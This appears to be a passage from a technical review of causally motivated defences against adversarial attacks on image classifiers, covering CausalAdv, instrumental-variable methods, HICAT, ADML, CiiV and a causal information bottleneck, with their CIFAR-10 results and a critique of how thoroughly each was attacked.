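The number λ sets how much the causal term counts. CausalAdv and three later methods have roughly this form but use different causal terms. All four use the term only during training, then discard its helper networks, masks and weights. This leaves an ordinary network with usable gradients, no randomness and no cleaning step, so AutoAttack is well suited to testing it. An obvious baseline is the same network trained without the causal term.

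### CausalAdv's objective

CausalAdv's remedy is to make the relation between style and label, given the picture, the same for natural and attacked pictures. Write X for a natural picture, X̃ for an attacked one, s for a style and d for a distance between two probability distributions. Zhang and colleagues set out to minimise

d( P(Y | X), P(Y | X̃) ) + λ · average over s of d( P(Y | X, s), P(Y | X̃, s) )

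The first part aligns the label given the picture, and the second aligns the label given both picture and style. Nobody can write these distributions down, so Zhang and colleagues replace the distances with cross-entropy losses L, which a classifier lowers by giving the correct label on both kinds of picture:

L(h(x + δ), y) + γ · L(h(x), y) + λ · [ L(g(x + δ), y) + β · L(g(x), y) ]

Here h is the classifier that makes the final predictions, g is a second classifier that uses only the style, and δ is a perturbation found by PGD. Both classifiers take the same representation as input, the list of numbers that the network's earlier layers compute from the picture, so training g also changes h.

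The part in square brackets is odd because it trains g to use the correlation that Zhang and colleagues blame for the vulnerability. The reasoning is that the correlation does no harm if it stays the same under attack. That may be right, but it means CausalAdv leaves style in the network and is meant to make it a dependable clue.

There are endless possible styles, so averaging over all of them is impossible. Zhang and colleagues instead treat a picture's style as a random vector with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The network computes its mean μ, and they choose its variance σ² by hand. If g is linear, with one weight vector W_j for each class j, the average loss is at most

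log Σ exp( (W_j − W_y) · μ + (σ²/2) · ‖W_j − W_y‖² )

where the sum runs over the classes and y is the correct one. Without the last term, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy at the mean style. The last term gives every wrong class a head start. Suppose σ is 1 and the weight vectors for "ship" and "truck" are 2 apart. The head start is then 2, so a lead of 3 for "ship" counts as a lead of only 1, and with just these two classes the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Minimising the bound pushes g to leave a margin between classes, which is a familiar way of making a classifier more stable and needs no causal argument.

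The remaining problem is how to find the style. The causal graph makes content and style independent, so Zhang and colleagues want the estimates of the two to be independent as well. If r is the shared representation, the content estimate is W_c · r and the mean style is W_s · r. They choose W_s so that

W_s · M · W_cᵀ = 0

where M is the covariance matrix of the representation. When M is the identity matrix, this says that the two sets of weights are perpendicular. In general it makes the two estimates uncorrelated, and if the representation follows a normal distribution, uncorrelated also means independent. Without that assumption the step fails. A number spread evenly around zero is uncorrelated with its own square, for example, although it determines the square completely.

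This construction defines style as whatever part of the representation the label classifier does not use. If the representation consisted of two numbers and h used the first, g would get the second. Nothing in the training makes the second number describe lighting or background rather than, for example, the shape of the hull. So whether CausalAdv's style matches the style in the causal graph is an open question.

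CausalAdv-M sets γ to zero, so it is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues plus the style term. CausalAdv-T adds the style term to TRADES, which includes a loss on clean pictures and pulls the prediction on each attacked picture towards the network's prediction on the clean one. Setting λ to zero gives an exact control for either version.

### CausalAdv's own tests

Zhang and colleagues used each method to train a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. They report results from the point in training with the best robust accuracy and from the end of training. The attack is twenty-step PGD at 8/255. All figures are percentages.

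| Training | Clean, best stage | PGD, best stage | Clean, end | PGD, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 83.56 | 51.92 | 84.65 | 46.38 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 83.72 | 51.82 |
| TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 82.91 | 52.80 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 81.62 | 53.64 |

The largest gain is CausalAdv-M's 5.4-point lead over Mądry training at the end of training. Most of it reflects robust overfitting, in which long adversarial training keeps improving robustness on the training images while robustness on new images falls. Mądry training loses 5.5 points between its best stage and the end, and CausalAdv-M loses 2.6. Stopping Mądry training at its best stage gives 51.92% robust accuracy, about the same as CausalAdv-M at the end. With both methods at their best stage, the style term raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.1. Added to TRADES, it raises robust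 accuracy by 0.9 points.

These results come from a version in which g is a neural network, although the bound above holds only for a linear g. The linear version gains 1.4 points over Mądry training and 0.7 over TRADES. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 in CausalAdv-T lowered accuracy under PGD to 52.07%, which is worse than TRADES without any style term.

AutoAttack gives a better measure. Under it, Mądry training on WRN-34-10, a larger network, reaches 49.58% accuracy and CausalAdv-M 51.56%, while TRADES reaches 52.46% and CausalAdv-T 54.09%. The style term therefore adds 2.0 points to Mądry training and 1.6 to TRADES. Zhang and colleagues also list hypersphere embedding, a non-causal variant of adversarial training, at 53.74%, so other training changes can come within half a point of CausalAdv's best result.

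The paper includes several standard checks for gradient masking, and CausalAdv-M passes them. At the end of training, the ResNet-18's accuracy is 59.17% under single-step FGSM, which is higher than under PGD, and 83.65% under a black-box attack.

Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which added CausalAdv's own training loss to PGD's objective. Accuracy fell from 51.82% to 51.68%, and they concluded that the defence is "genuinely robust". But in the same section they report that running plain PGD for longer, for a hundred steps, lowered accuracy to 48.05%, so their adaptive attack was weaker than one that ignored the defence.

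The likely reason is that the style classifier g plays no part in the final prediction, so an attacker who tries to raise g's loss as well as h's wastes part of a fixed budget. This breaks the rule from Tramèr and colleagues that a higher attack loss should always mean the attack is closer to succeeding. A better adaptive attack would drop the style term and optimise harder against h.

The hundred-step figure also shows that PGD had not converged after twenty steps, which weakens every comparison in the table above. Zhang and colleagues give no hundred-step figure for Mądry training, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain at a hundred steps. The AutoAttack comparison doesn't have this problem, so its gains of about two points are more reliable.

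### Instrumental variable regression on a network's features

The economist David Card used distance from a college as an instrument to estimate how schooling affects earnings, because ability and family background affect both. Living near a college makes people more likely to study, and presumably affects their pay in no other way. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) applies the same idea inside an adversarially trained network.

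The method takes features from the network's last convolutional layer for both the clean picture and the attacked one. The attacked features are the treatment, like schooling in the earlier example. The instrument, Z, is the difference between the two sets of features. The outcome is a set of "causal features", which would lead the rest of the network to the right label despite the attack.

Nobody can observe causal features directly, so Kim and colleagues train a small network to estimate them. This network takes a feature difference and outputs a correction, which they add to the clean features. They train it and a second small network against each other. The second network distorts the difference as harmfully as possible, subject to a penalty that keeps the result close to real attacks.

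The corrected features do lead to high accuracy under attack, but computing them requires the clean picture, which a deployed classifier doesn't have. Kim and colleagues therefore use them only as a training target. They look for a small perturbation, within the usual budget, that makes the network's output on the clean picture resemble its output from the corrected features. Then they train the network with

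adversarial training loss + KL( prediction from causal features ‖ prediction from attacked features )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The network learns to respond to an attacked picture as it would have if the perturbation had been helpful instead of harmful.

An instrument has to meet three conditions, and the evidence that Kim and colleagues' instrument meets them is poor. The first condition is that the instrument is independent of the confounder. They infer this from the fact that adversarially trained networks have some robust accuracy, but robust accuracy doesn't show independence. Their instrument comes from an attack that uses both the picture and its label, so anything that influences the picture and label can also influence the instrument, which was not true of the coin toss in the camera app.

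The second condition is that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. To test it, Kim and colleagues fed Z alone into the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0%, which they took as a sign that Z carries no information about the label. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a signal with no information would be right about 10% of the time. The network's answer was instead practically always wrong, which narrows the label down to the other nine classes. One would expect this from a perturbation that pushes features away from the true class, and it counts against the condition.

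The third condition, that the instrument is related to the treatment, holds by construction, since the attacked features are the clean features plus Z.

The method may still work as a training technique. Kim and colleagues added it to plain adversarial training and to four newer variants (TRADES, MART, AWP and HELP) on three network designs. They then ran six standard attacks, none of them specific to the method. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest of the six, rose in all fifteen cases, by 2.0 to 3.9 points over plain adversarial training and by 0.6 to 1.3 points over the newer variants.

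The causal term adds less when the baseline is stronger. On ResNet-18, it raises the score of plain adversarial training from 43.0% to 46.2%, but that of TRADES only from 46.1% to 46.7%. Switching to TRADES and adding the causal term therefore seem to provide much the same benefit.

### Separating objects from backgrounds

Other researchers had already used helpful perturbations to create training targets, without describing them in causal terms. They slightly change a picture so that the network becomes more confident of the correct class, and call the result an inverse adversarial example. Training then pulls the prediction on the attacked picture towards this more confident prediction. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used heat maps of the regions that influence the network's answer to show that the added confidence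 came increasingly from the background. With a picture of a ship, for example, the network would learn to rely on the water.

Their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the background's contribution from the target altogether. But when they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped for many classes, while for others it barely changed or improved. Their new method, HICAT, therefore decides picture by picture how much to subtract:

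corrected target = z − w · z_B

Here z is the vector of the network's class scores on the inverse adversarial example, z_B is the vector of its scores when only the background of that example is visible, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The loss adds two terms to adversarial training. The first pulls predictions on attacked images towards the corrected target. The second favours a large component of z perpendicular to z_B, and this term counts most when the role of the background is unclear.

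To find w, Luo and colleagues compare two probabilities that a separate classifier gives the correct class. One is for the full picture, p, and the other is for a version with the object replaced by noise, p′. The resulting score is

b = (p − p′) / ( |p − p′| + a small constant )

and w is (1 − b)/2. (Their formula uses separate terms for positive and negative differences, but it reduces to this one.) A second network learns to predict b from the picture, so that training doesn't have to repeat the comparison at every step.

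However, dividing a number by its absolute value leaves little more than its sign. Suppose the classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.90 on the full picture and 0.85 on the water alone. Then b is almost 1, w is almost 0, and HICAT subtracts almost nothing, although the water alone was nearly enough for the answer. If the two probabilities are swapped, w is almost 1. The network that predicts b will smooth this out somewhat, because it gives intermediate values when it is uncertain. Even so, the score mostly detects backgrounds that give the answer a higher probability without the object than with it, which is a much narrower category than all the backgrounds the classifier relies on.

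HICAT is also less strict than the causal diagnosis, since it is designed to keep background evidence that it classifies as helpful, even though the background doesn't cause the label. This is probably sensible, because non-causal features can be large and hard to attack.

Together, HICAT's additions raise a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.21% to 50.25% and its clean accuracy from 78.10% to 79.28%. The estimate of b accounts for only part of this improvement. With w fixed at one half for every picture, the corrected target alone gives 49.18%, and estimating w raises that to 49.81%. Estimating w makes a larger difference on the larger WRN-28-10, where it raises the complete method's accuracy from 52.99% to 54.56%.

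The best evidence that separating object from background contributes to robustness comes from a test of the masks. Luo and colleagues normally locate the object with a rough heat map. When they replaced it with increasingly accurate outlines, WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack rose at each step, from 54.56% to 56.10%. If the method were only a generic regulariser, there would be no obvious reason for better outlines to help. However, the best outlines came from SAM, a large segmentation model, so the network also received information from outside its training set.

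HICAT may be more useful for its efficiency. Luo and colleagues reached 61.32% on WRN-28-10 with 200,000 generated pictures and 100 passes through the data, compared with 61.38% for a non-causal method that used 100 million generated pictures and 2,000 passes. That would be a large reduction in data and training, but their comparison includes no ordinary network trained on the same 200,000 pictures. They do give a matched comparison with 50,000 pictures, in which HICAT reached 58.11% and training on uncorrected inverse adversarial examples reached 54.59%.

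Luo and colleagues tested HICAT against AutoAttack and several iterative attacks run for up to 500 steps, but they did not design an attack specifically for it. HICAT outperformed the comparison methods throughout.

### Weighting attacks by a causal parameter

*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023) reports much larger gains. Its method is causal in a different sense from the other three. The causal parameter is the effect of a perturbation on the network's prediction. It does not concern which features of a picture cause its label, so even complete success would be little evidence of whether attackers exploit non-causal features.

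Double machine learning is a way of estimating a treatment's effect when many other variables influence both treatment and outcome. Suppose a doctor's choice of dose t depends on a patient's history x, which also affects blood pressure y. The simplest version assumes

y = f(x) + θ · t + u

t = g(x) + v

where θ is the effect of the dose, and u and v are whatever the history can't explain. One model predicts blood pressure from the history and another predicts the dose. Comparing the leftovers from the two predictions then gives θ. To avoid bias, the analyst fits the models on one half of the data, estimates θ on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages.

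In adversarial double machine learning, or ADML, the picture is the history, the perturbation is the dose and the network's prediction is the blood pressure. Lee and colleagues count only perturbations that succeed in changing the answer. They derive an estimate of θ that grows with two things: how steeply the prediction changes with the perturbation, and how unsure the network is of its wrong answer. Minimising this estimate directly would be too expensive, so they minimise a substitute:

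τ · L(f(x + t), y) + L(f(x), y), with τ = 1/p − 1

where p is the probability the network gives to the wrong class it has chosen. If p is 0.9, the attacked picture gets a weight of 0.11. At 0.5 the weight is 1, and at 0.25 it is 3. So ADML is adversarial training that concentrates on successful attacks where the network is only just wrong, and almost ignores those where it is confidently wrong.

It isn't clear that this problem needs causal inference. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, explain the basic difficulty of causal inference with the example of a cancer patient who either receives chemotherapy or does not. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so the effect on that patient is unobservable. But anyone can run a neural network on the same picture with and without the perturbation, and the difference between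 the two outputs is the exact effect, with no confounding to remove. The losses ADML ends up using are computed from just those two runs.

Data splitting doesn't carry over well either. ADML divides each batch in half, applying ordinary adversarial training to one half and the extra loss to the other. The guarantee against bias depends on keeping the data for these two roles separate, but both halves update the same network in the same step, and over several passes a picture can land in either half.

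Lee and colleagues apply ADML for ten more passes through the data after ordinary adversarial training. On four convolutional networks with CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 to 8.6 points. For a ResNet-18 first given plain adversarial training, this accuracy rises from 49.5% to 55.6%, and clean accuracy also rises slightly. On four vision transformers, the change ranges from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 7.4. For a WRN-28-10 already trained with generated images, ADML raises accuracy from 64.0% to 70.5%, about three points below the much larger network that leads RobustBench.

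Ten more passes of training can't explain the 6.1-point gain, because variants of ADML that didn't restrict the extra loss to successful attacks scored 49.1% and 49.2% on ResNet-18, slightly below the starting point. ADML without batch splitting scored 51.0%, so splitting accounts for 4.6 points of the gain. This is strange, because the theoretical justification for splitting doesn't apply here.

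The size of the estimated causal parameter doesn't reliably indicate robustness either. For ResNet-18, ADML reduced it to 67% of its previous size on CIFAR-10 and to 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, but the gains under AutoAttack were almost the same, at 6.1 and 5.8 points.

The attack results suggest that ADML causes a mild form of gradient masking. For a VGG-16 network with plain adversarial training, accuracy is 48.1% under thirty-step PGD and 46.3% under AutoAttack, a difference of 1.8 points. With ADML the figures are 61.7% and 54.5%, so PGD misses adversarial examples for 7.2% of the test images. ADML seems to make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without making the network equally more robust. AutoAttack corrects for at least part of this, and one of its component attacks alone lowers accuracy to 55.0%, so the stronger attacks roughly agree. Still, a gain this large in a network on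 which PGD performs poorly should be tested with a longer, purpose-built attack, and Lee and colleagues compare only standard attacks.

### How large the gains are

These are the gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, each over the same network and training method without the causal term:

| Method | What the causal term does | Gain in points | Adapted attack in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Trains a second classifier on the style | 1.6 to 2.0 | Yes, but weaker than longer PGD |
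| Instrumental variable regression | Matches predictions from corrected features | 0.6 to 3.9 | No |
| HICAT | Subtracts background evidence from the training target | 2.0 | No |
| ADML | Gives more weight to narrowly successful attacks | 3.2 to 8.6 (convolutional), −0.4 to 7.4 (transformers) | No |

In every case, most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. The results are fairly believable because adversarial training is a well-established defence and the finished networks have no special components that could disrupt an attack. But the causal term accounts for only a small share of the robustness, and differences that small are easy to produce in other ways.

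Two papers by Kim, Lee and Ro show how easily baseline results can change with training details. Both report plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD, the same budget and 120 passes through the data. Kim and colleagues measured 43.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Lee and colleagues measured 49.5%. The papers differ in details such as the learning rate (0.1 against 0.5), and the resulting gap of 6.5 points is larger than any gain from instrumental variable regression. Kim and colleagues' network reached 46.2% with the causal term, which is still below the 49.5% that Lee and colleagues measured without one.

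Non-causal methods bring improvements of similar size. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training as well as the pictures, takes the same ResNet-18 from 49.5% to 54.0%, more than twice the gain that CausalAdv or HICAT adds to its own baseline. ADML still adds 5.7 points on top of AWP, so its gain, unlike that of instrumental variable regression, doesn't shrink when the baseline is stronger. ADML is therefore the most interesting result of the four, and the one for which a test by a determined attacker would matter most.

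## Instrumental variables and random image masks

CiiV, the defence by Tang and colleagues whose causal graph contains an unseen confounder, does not train on adversarial examples. Any robustness it shows must therefore come from its instrumental variable, the accompanying random noise, or an attack that failed to work properly. The last possibility needs particular care because the paper has two versions, both released in 2021, with different experiments. The first includes an EOT test but not AutoAttack, and the second includes AutoAttack but not EOT.

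### The linear estimate

Tang and colleagues begin with a model in which every variable is a single number. Let c be the confounder, r the instrument and h the part of x that depends on neither:

x = a · c + b · r + h

y = w · x + k · c

The goal is to find w, the effect of x on y. Fitting a line to x and y gives the wrong slope, because c moves both. But r is independent of c and h, so

cov(r, x) = b · var(r)

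cov(r, y) = w · b · var(r)

Dividing the second covariance by the first gives w without requiring anyone to observe c. Suppose w is 2, k is 3, a and b are 1, and c, r and h each have variance 1. A line fitted to x and y then has a slope of 3, while the instrument gives the correct answer, 2. The coin toss in the camera app worked the same way.

### From the linear model to a masked picture

In CiiV, x becomes a picture, r becomes a random mask and a deep network replaces the linear weights. The mask imitates the retina, which samples the centre of gaze more densely than the edges. In the paper's first version, a picture goes through these steps:

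1. The program picks a centre at random from nine points, arranged in a three-by-three grid.
2. It keeps or blanks each pixel at random. Pixels far from the centre are more likely to go blank.
3. It adds a random number to each colour value and records a 1 if the result is positive and a 0 otherwise. A second set of channels does the reverse, so that it responds to dark values. Tang and colleagues compare this step to setting a camera's exposure.
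4. It repeats the exposure step N times (three by default), averages the copies and applies the mask.
5. The network classifies the result. By default the whole procedure runs with 15 masks, and CiiV averages the outputs.

The masks are mild. In one of the three variants that Tang and colleagues tried, the chance of keeping a pixel at distance d from the mask's centre is 1.1 − d/100, so every pixel within ten pixels of the centre is kept. On a 32×32-pixel image with an off-centre mask, the farthest corner is about 38 pixels from the mask's centre, and a pixel there is still kept 72% of the time. The three variants performed almost identically.

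The exposure step removes far more. With the default noise range listed for CIFAR-10, a value of 0.5 becomes a 1 in the bright channel 78% of the time. An attacker who changes that value by the full 8/255 allowed raises the chance to between 79% and 80%, so the perturbation changes fewer than 2% of the recorded bits in that channel.

Random masks make the network's output jump about, so CiiV adds a consistency loss to the ordinary cross-entropy. If f(x, r) stands for the features that the network computes from picture x under mask r, the loss is

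average over r of ‖ f(x, r) − mean of f(x, r) over all masks ‖₁

With only two masks, this is half the distance between the two sets of features. A network that recognises a ship by its outline should produce similar features wherever the mask is centred. If the network relies on a small patch of texture instead, its features will change when the mask or the noise breaks up the patch, and the loss penalises that change.

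This procedure is only weakly related to the linear estimate. Tang and colleagues approximate P(Y | do(X)) by averaging the network's outputs over masks, whereas the linear estimate is a ratio. In the numerical example, averaging over r leaves x = c + h and y = 2x + 3c. A line fitted to these has a slope of 3.5, further from the truth than the slope of 3 obtained without any instrument. The instrument is useful because it changes x independently of c, and averaging over the instrument removes that variation.

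### Whether the mask is an instrument

An instrument must be independent of the confounder. CiiV's instrument meets this condition because it is a mask produced by a random number generator. In this respect it is much better than the one Kim and colleagues used in adversarial training, which they computed from an attack on the image and its label.

The instrument must also affect the outcome, and only through the picture. In CiiV, the mask cannot affect the outcome Y if Y is the training-set label, because someone assigned that label before the program drew the mask. A textbook instrumental-variable estimate of the picture's effect on the label would therefore be zero. In the camera app example, people tagged the picture after it was tinted, so the tint could affect their tags.

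Tang and colleagues define Y as the model's prediction, which the mask clearly does affect. But this definition leaves hardly any confounding to remove. A trained network computes its prediction from the picture alone, so a shadow or a texture can influence the prediction only through the picture. The correlation between shadows and labels caused harm earlier, during training, by shaping the network's weights.

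The remaining assumption is that confounding patterns are local and fragile while causal features are global. If so, masks and noise will damage confounders more than causes, and the consistency loss will favour causes. But for any class of pictures where the assumption is false, the procedure will remove a thin causal feature such as a ship's rigging and keep a large shortcut such as the water. In the first version, clean accuracy was 75.00% with CiiV and 87.44% without a defence, so the training discards a good deal of useful information, though we can't tell from these figures how much of it was causal.

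### Results on CIFAR-10

The second version reports accuracy of 86.89% on clean images, 50.75% under ten-step PGD, and 43.23% under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm. The clean and AutoAttack figures are close to the 87.14% and 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Matching those results without adversarial examples in training would be a considerable achievement. Under AutoAttack in the l2 norm, the reported accuracy is 82.48%. If the l2 budget was 128/255, as in the first version, this is within 2.4 points of the 84.86% that Wang and colleagues reached with adversarial training on generated images.

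The first version gives more detail about how CiiV compares with other defences. All the models are ResNet-18s, and the figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, l-infinity | PGD, l2 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.44 | 0.22 | 9.61 | 12.11 |
| Adversarial training | 71.65 | 37.03 | 56.25 | 38.05 |
| Randomised smoothing | 80.81 | 21.74 | 56.16 | 76.74 |
| CiiV | 75.00 | 38.03 | 74.54 | 75.23 |

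Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image several times and combines the predictions for the noisy copies. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

CiiV averages 62.71% over these columns and a single-step attack, compared with 55.95% for randomised smoothing and 49.40% for adversarial training. Most of its lead over adversarial training comes from the last two columns. Against PGD in the l-infinity norm the lead is one point, and the baseline is weak, since adversarial training reached 51.92% on the same type of network in the CausalAdv experiments. On mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 100 classes, adversarial training scored 17.71% against this attack and CiiV scored 15.61%.

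CiiV also takes nearly as long to train as adversarial training, because it processes every picture under many masks. One pass through the data took 264 seconds, compared with 296 for adversarial training and 18 for ordinary training, although running the masks in parallel would reduce CiiV's time.

The results in the last two columns are hard to believe. The l2 attack lowers CiiV's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and under C&W its accuracy is slightly higher than on clean pictures. Searching through a hundred random perturbations lowers accuracy to 74.24%. That search allows larger perturbations in l2 norm, so the comparison isn't exact, but a white-box attack that achieves about as little as random noise is probably not working.

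The l2 figure can be checked with little compute by shrinking the l-infinity perturbations until each value moves by 2.3 levels instead of 8, which brings them inside the l2 budget. If the shrunken perturbations lower accuracy by more than half a point, the l2 figure is an artefact.

### Attacks that account for the noise

Tang and colleagues say that CiiV's sampling layer is fully differentiable and that CiiV is therefore "guaranteed not to suffer from gradient obfuscation". However, the exposure step rounds each value to 0 or 1, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Such rounding is a standard cause of gradient masking. The layer avoids a zero gradient by dividing x plus the noise by its size and treating the size as a constant when computing gradients. The output is still 0 or 1, but the derivative is now 1/(x + noise) whenever that sum is positive.

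This substitute derivative becomes very large when x plus the noise is near zero. It is 1.25 when the sum is 0.8 but 1,000 when the sum is 0.001, so a few values near zero can dominate the gradient. For most colour values the derivative has no finite average, so averaging more draws doesn't give a stable estimate.

It would also explain the unusual columns in the table. PGD in the l-infinity norm uses only the sign of each component, so enormous components do limited harm to the attack. In the l2 norm, PGD scales the whole gradient to a fixed length, so a few enormous components take up almost the entire step. Randomised smoothing is also noisy but has ordinary derivatives, and the same l2 attack lowers its accuracy by 25 points.

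The first version did include attacks meant to deal with noise. EOT-PGD, which combines ten gradients before each of its twenty steps, lowered CiiV's accuracy from 38.03% to 35.57%. A separate EOT attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 42.30%. Tang and colleagues concluded that CiiV is "effectively immune" to such attacks and that randomised smoothing is much more vulnerable. But EOT-PGD lowered randomised smoothing's accuracy by 2.1 points and CiiV's by 2.5, so the results do not support the claim that randomised smoothing is much more vulnerable.

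They also tried BPDA, with the identity function in place of the sampling layer, and accuracy rose to 63.82%. They took this as proof that the layer does not obfuscate gradients, but it only shows that the identity function was a bad substitute, which is unsurprising because the layer turns colour values into noisy bits. A good substitute is easy to derive. Averaged over the noise, the bright channel's output rises linearly with x, with a slope of about 0.56 for most values, and the dark channel's output falls at the same rate. An attacker could use the real layer in the forward pass and these constant slopes in the backward pass, and average over many draws.

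They also ran a test they call adaptive, adding the consistency loss to PGD's objective. Accuracy fell to 36.56% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 95.80% to 98.29% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They attribute the rise to MNIST's lack of confounding patterns. A simpler explanation is that the extra term diverted PGD from causing misclassifications, as a similar term did with CausalAdv.

Two hundred gradient computations per picture is also a small effort. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) revisited five random defences that others had broken with EOT. They found that plain PGD without averaging also worked if it took more and smaller steps, because the noise averages out over successive steps. It succeeded at least 96.1% of the time, but took between 200 and 40,000 steps. They found EOT worthwhile only when a defence has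 a lot of randomness. CiiV, which replaces colour values with random bits, may well be such a defence.

The AutoAttack results in the second version are harder to interpret because Tang and colleagues don't say whether they averaged gradients over several draws, as Croce and Hein do for randomised defences, or whether the noise changed between steps. AutoAttack also judges a perturbation's success from a single evaluation, so one unlucky draw can make a useless perturbation look like an adversarial example, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*. They evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, which raised the attack's success rate by up to ten percentage points on some models.

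### One noisy copy or five

Tang and colleagues also varied N, the number of noisy copies that CiiV averages before passing the image to the network. In the second version, accuracy under attack was 57.25% with one copy and 37.87% with five. In the first version, accuracy under twenty-step PGD also fell, from 41.54% with one copy to 32.76% with five, while clean accuracy rose from 65.58% to 76.59%.

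They argue that averaging restores the original picture, including the fragile patterns that the noise was meant to break. If so, the noise is a real regulariser, because a network trained on very noisy pictures can't learn faint patterns. This leaves an attacker less to exploit but also lowers clean accuracy.

But the attacker's gradient passes through the same copies, so it is averaged over five draws of the noise when there are five copies and comes from a single draw when there is one. PGD would then be weaker against the one-copy network even if both networks had equally many adversarial examples. Under both accounts, fewer copies should mean higher accuracy under PGD, so the experiment cannot be used to decide between them.

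The other experiments give mixed evidence. If the defence worked only by making gradients noisy, running the attack through 15 masks should help the attacker, since this averages over more random draws. But accuracy under PGD was about the same with 15 masks at test time (38.03%) as with one (37.78%). This is some evidence that the robustness is real, although the one-mask classifier also makes more mistakes without an attack, which could hide any help the attacker gets from more masks.

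Gao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to doubt random defences. If a model gives the same answer whatever the random draw, the randomness might as well not be there, so a defence that works by randomness must lose its effect as the model becomes stable. They prove this in a small example with two classes, where inputs follow bell curves centred on +1 and −1, each with standard deviation 1. Take an attacker who can shift an input by 0.5, and random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Among inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack, the share that survives is

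- 82.2% with no defence,
- 85.7% with noise added,
- 83.9% after adjusting the classifier to the noise, and
- 82.2% again after a majority vote over many draws.

Even the gain in the middle is partly overstated. The noise itself causes so many errors that robust accuracy, as a share of all inputs, falls from 69.1% without the defence to 60.9% with the noise.

CiiV fits this pattern as N rises, since averaging makes the system more stable and less robust. The consistency loss doesn't fit, because it also trains the network to be stable under random masks, yet adding it raised accuracy under PGD from 30.87% to 38.03%. The loss may improve robustness in a way this trade-off doesn't account for, or it may make the gradients less useful to PGD.

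To separate regularisation from noisy gradients, one could attack the trained networks with one and five copies, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws per step and the constant slopes for the exposure step. If accuracy with one copy falls towards accuracy with five as the draws increase, the gap came from noisy gradients. If both level off and the gap remains, the noise made the network more robust. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), an attack on a random defence should count as successful only when judged by the defence's average output, with enough draws to estimate that average well. Evaluations typically use only 10 to 30 draws.

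Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for including it. The stated reason for CiiV's randomness depends on the mask being an instrument, but most of that randomness is in the exposure noise.

### Moving the instrument from pixels to features

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, adopted CiiV's idea but added the noise inside the network. They argue that an instrument makes more sense for features, which represent what is in the picture, than for pixels.

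The starting point is the information bottleneck, a training method that makes a network keep what predicts the label and discard as much else about the picture as possible. In the common variational form, the last layer produces a bell curve for each feature instead of a single number, and the network draws a value from it. A penalty α pulls these curves towards a standard one, which reduces how much information about the picture the network stores.

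Hua and colleagues treat the noise in those draws as the instrument and the picture's style s as the confounder. Take two noisy versions of the same features, x₁ and x₂, and a linear model:

y₁ = w · x₁ + k · s

y₂ = w · x₂ + k · s

Subtracting removes the style, so w = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂). This is closer to a real instrumental-variable estimate than CiiV's average, since it uses the differences that the noise creates. In training, they compute a slope for each draw, namely the change in output divided by the size of the noise, and add a loss that penalises disagreement between the slopes:

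loss = bottleneck loss + β · Σ ‖ wᵢ − wⱼ ‖

Equal slopes mean that the output responds linearly to noise, but the network may still be using style. For example, a network whose output was five times a feature for water in the background would have a slope of 5 on every draw, so this loss would be zero. The noise doesn't distinguish content from style, so the added term can't either. The term may still help as a smoothness penalty, because a network that responds linearly to small changes has fewer sudden jumps for an attacker to find.

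On CIFAR-10, with AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, Hua and colleagues report these percentages:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack, l-infinity | AutoAttack, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck alone | 91.93 | 22.81 | 18.60 | 63.58 |
| CiiV, as they ran it | 89.50 | 33.62 | 26.33 | 70.24 |
| Bottleneck with causal term | 91.76 | 35.89 | 28.7 | 69.93 |

The causal term raises the bottleneck's accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack by ten points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On larger networks the gain is eight to nine points, and the lead over CiiV shrinks to about one point or less. Adversarial training does much better, reaching 61.20% under PGD in the same experiments, and Hua and colleagues suggest combining the two.

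The gain also depends heavily on the settings. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD with a larger budget of 50/255 was 38.98% for the bottleneck without the causal term and 53.71% with β at 0.05. Raising β to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 29.30%, lower than with the bottleneck alone.

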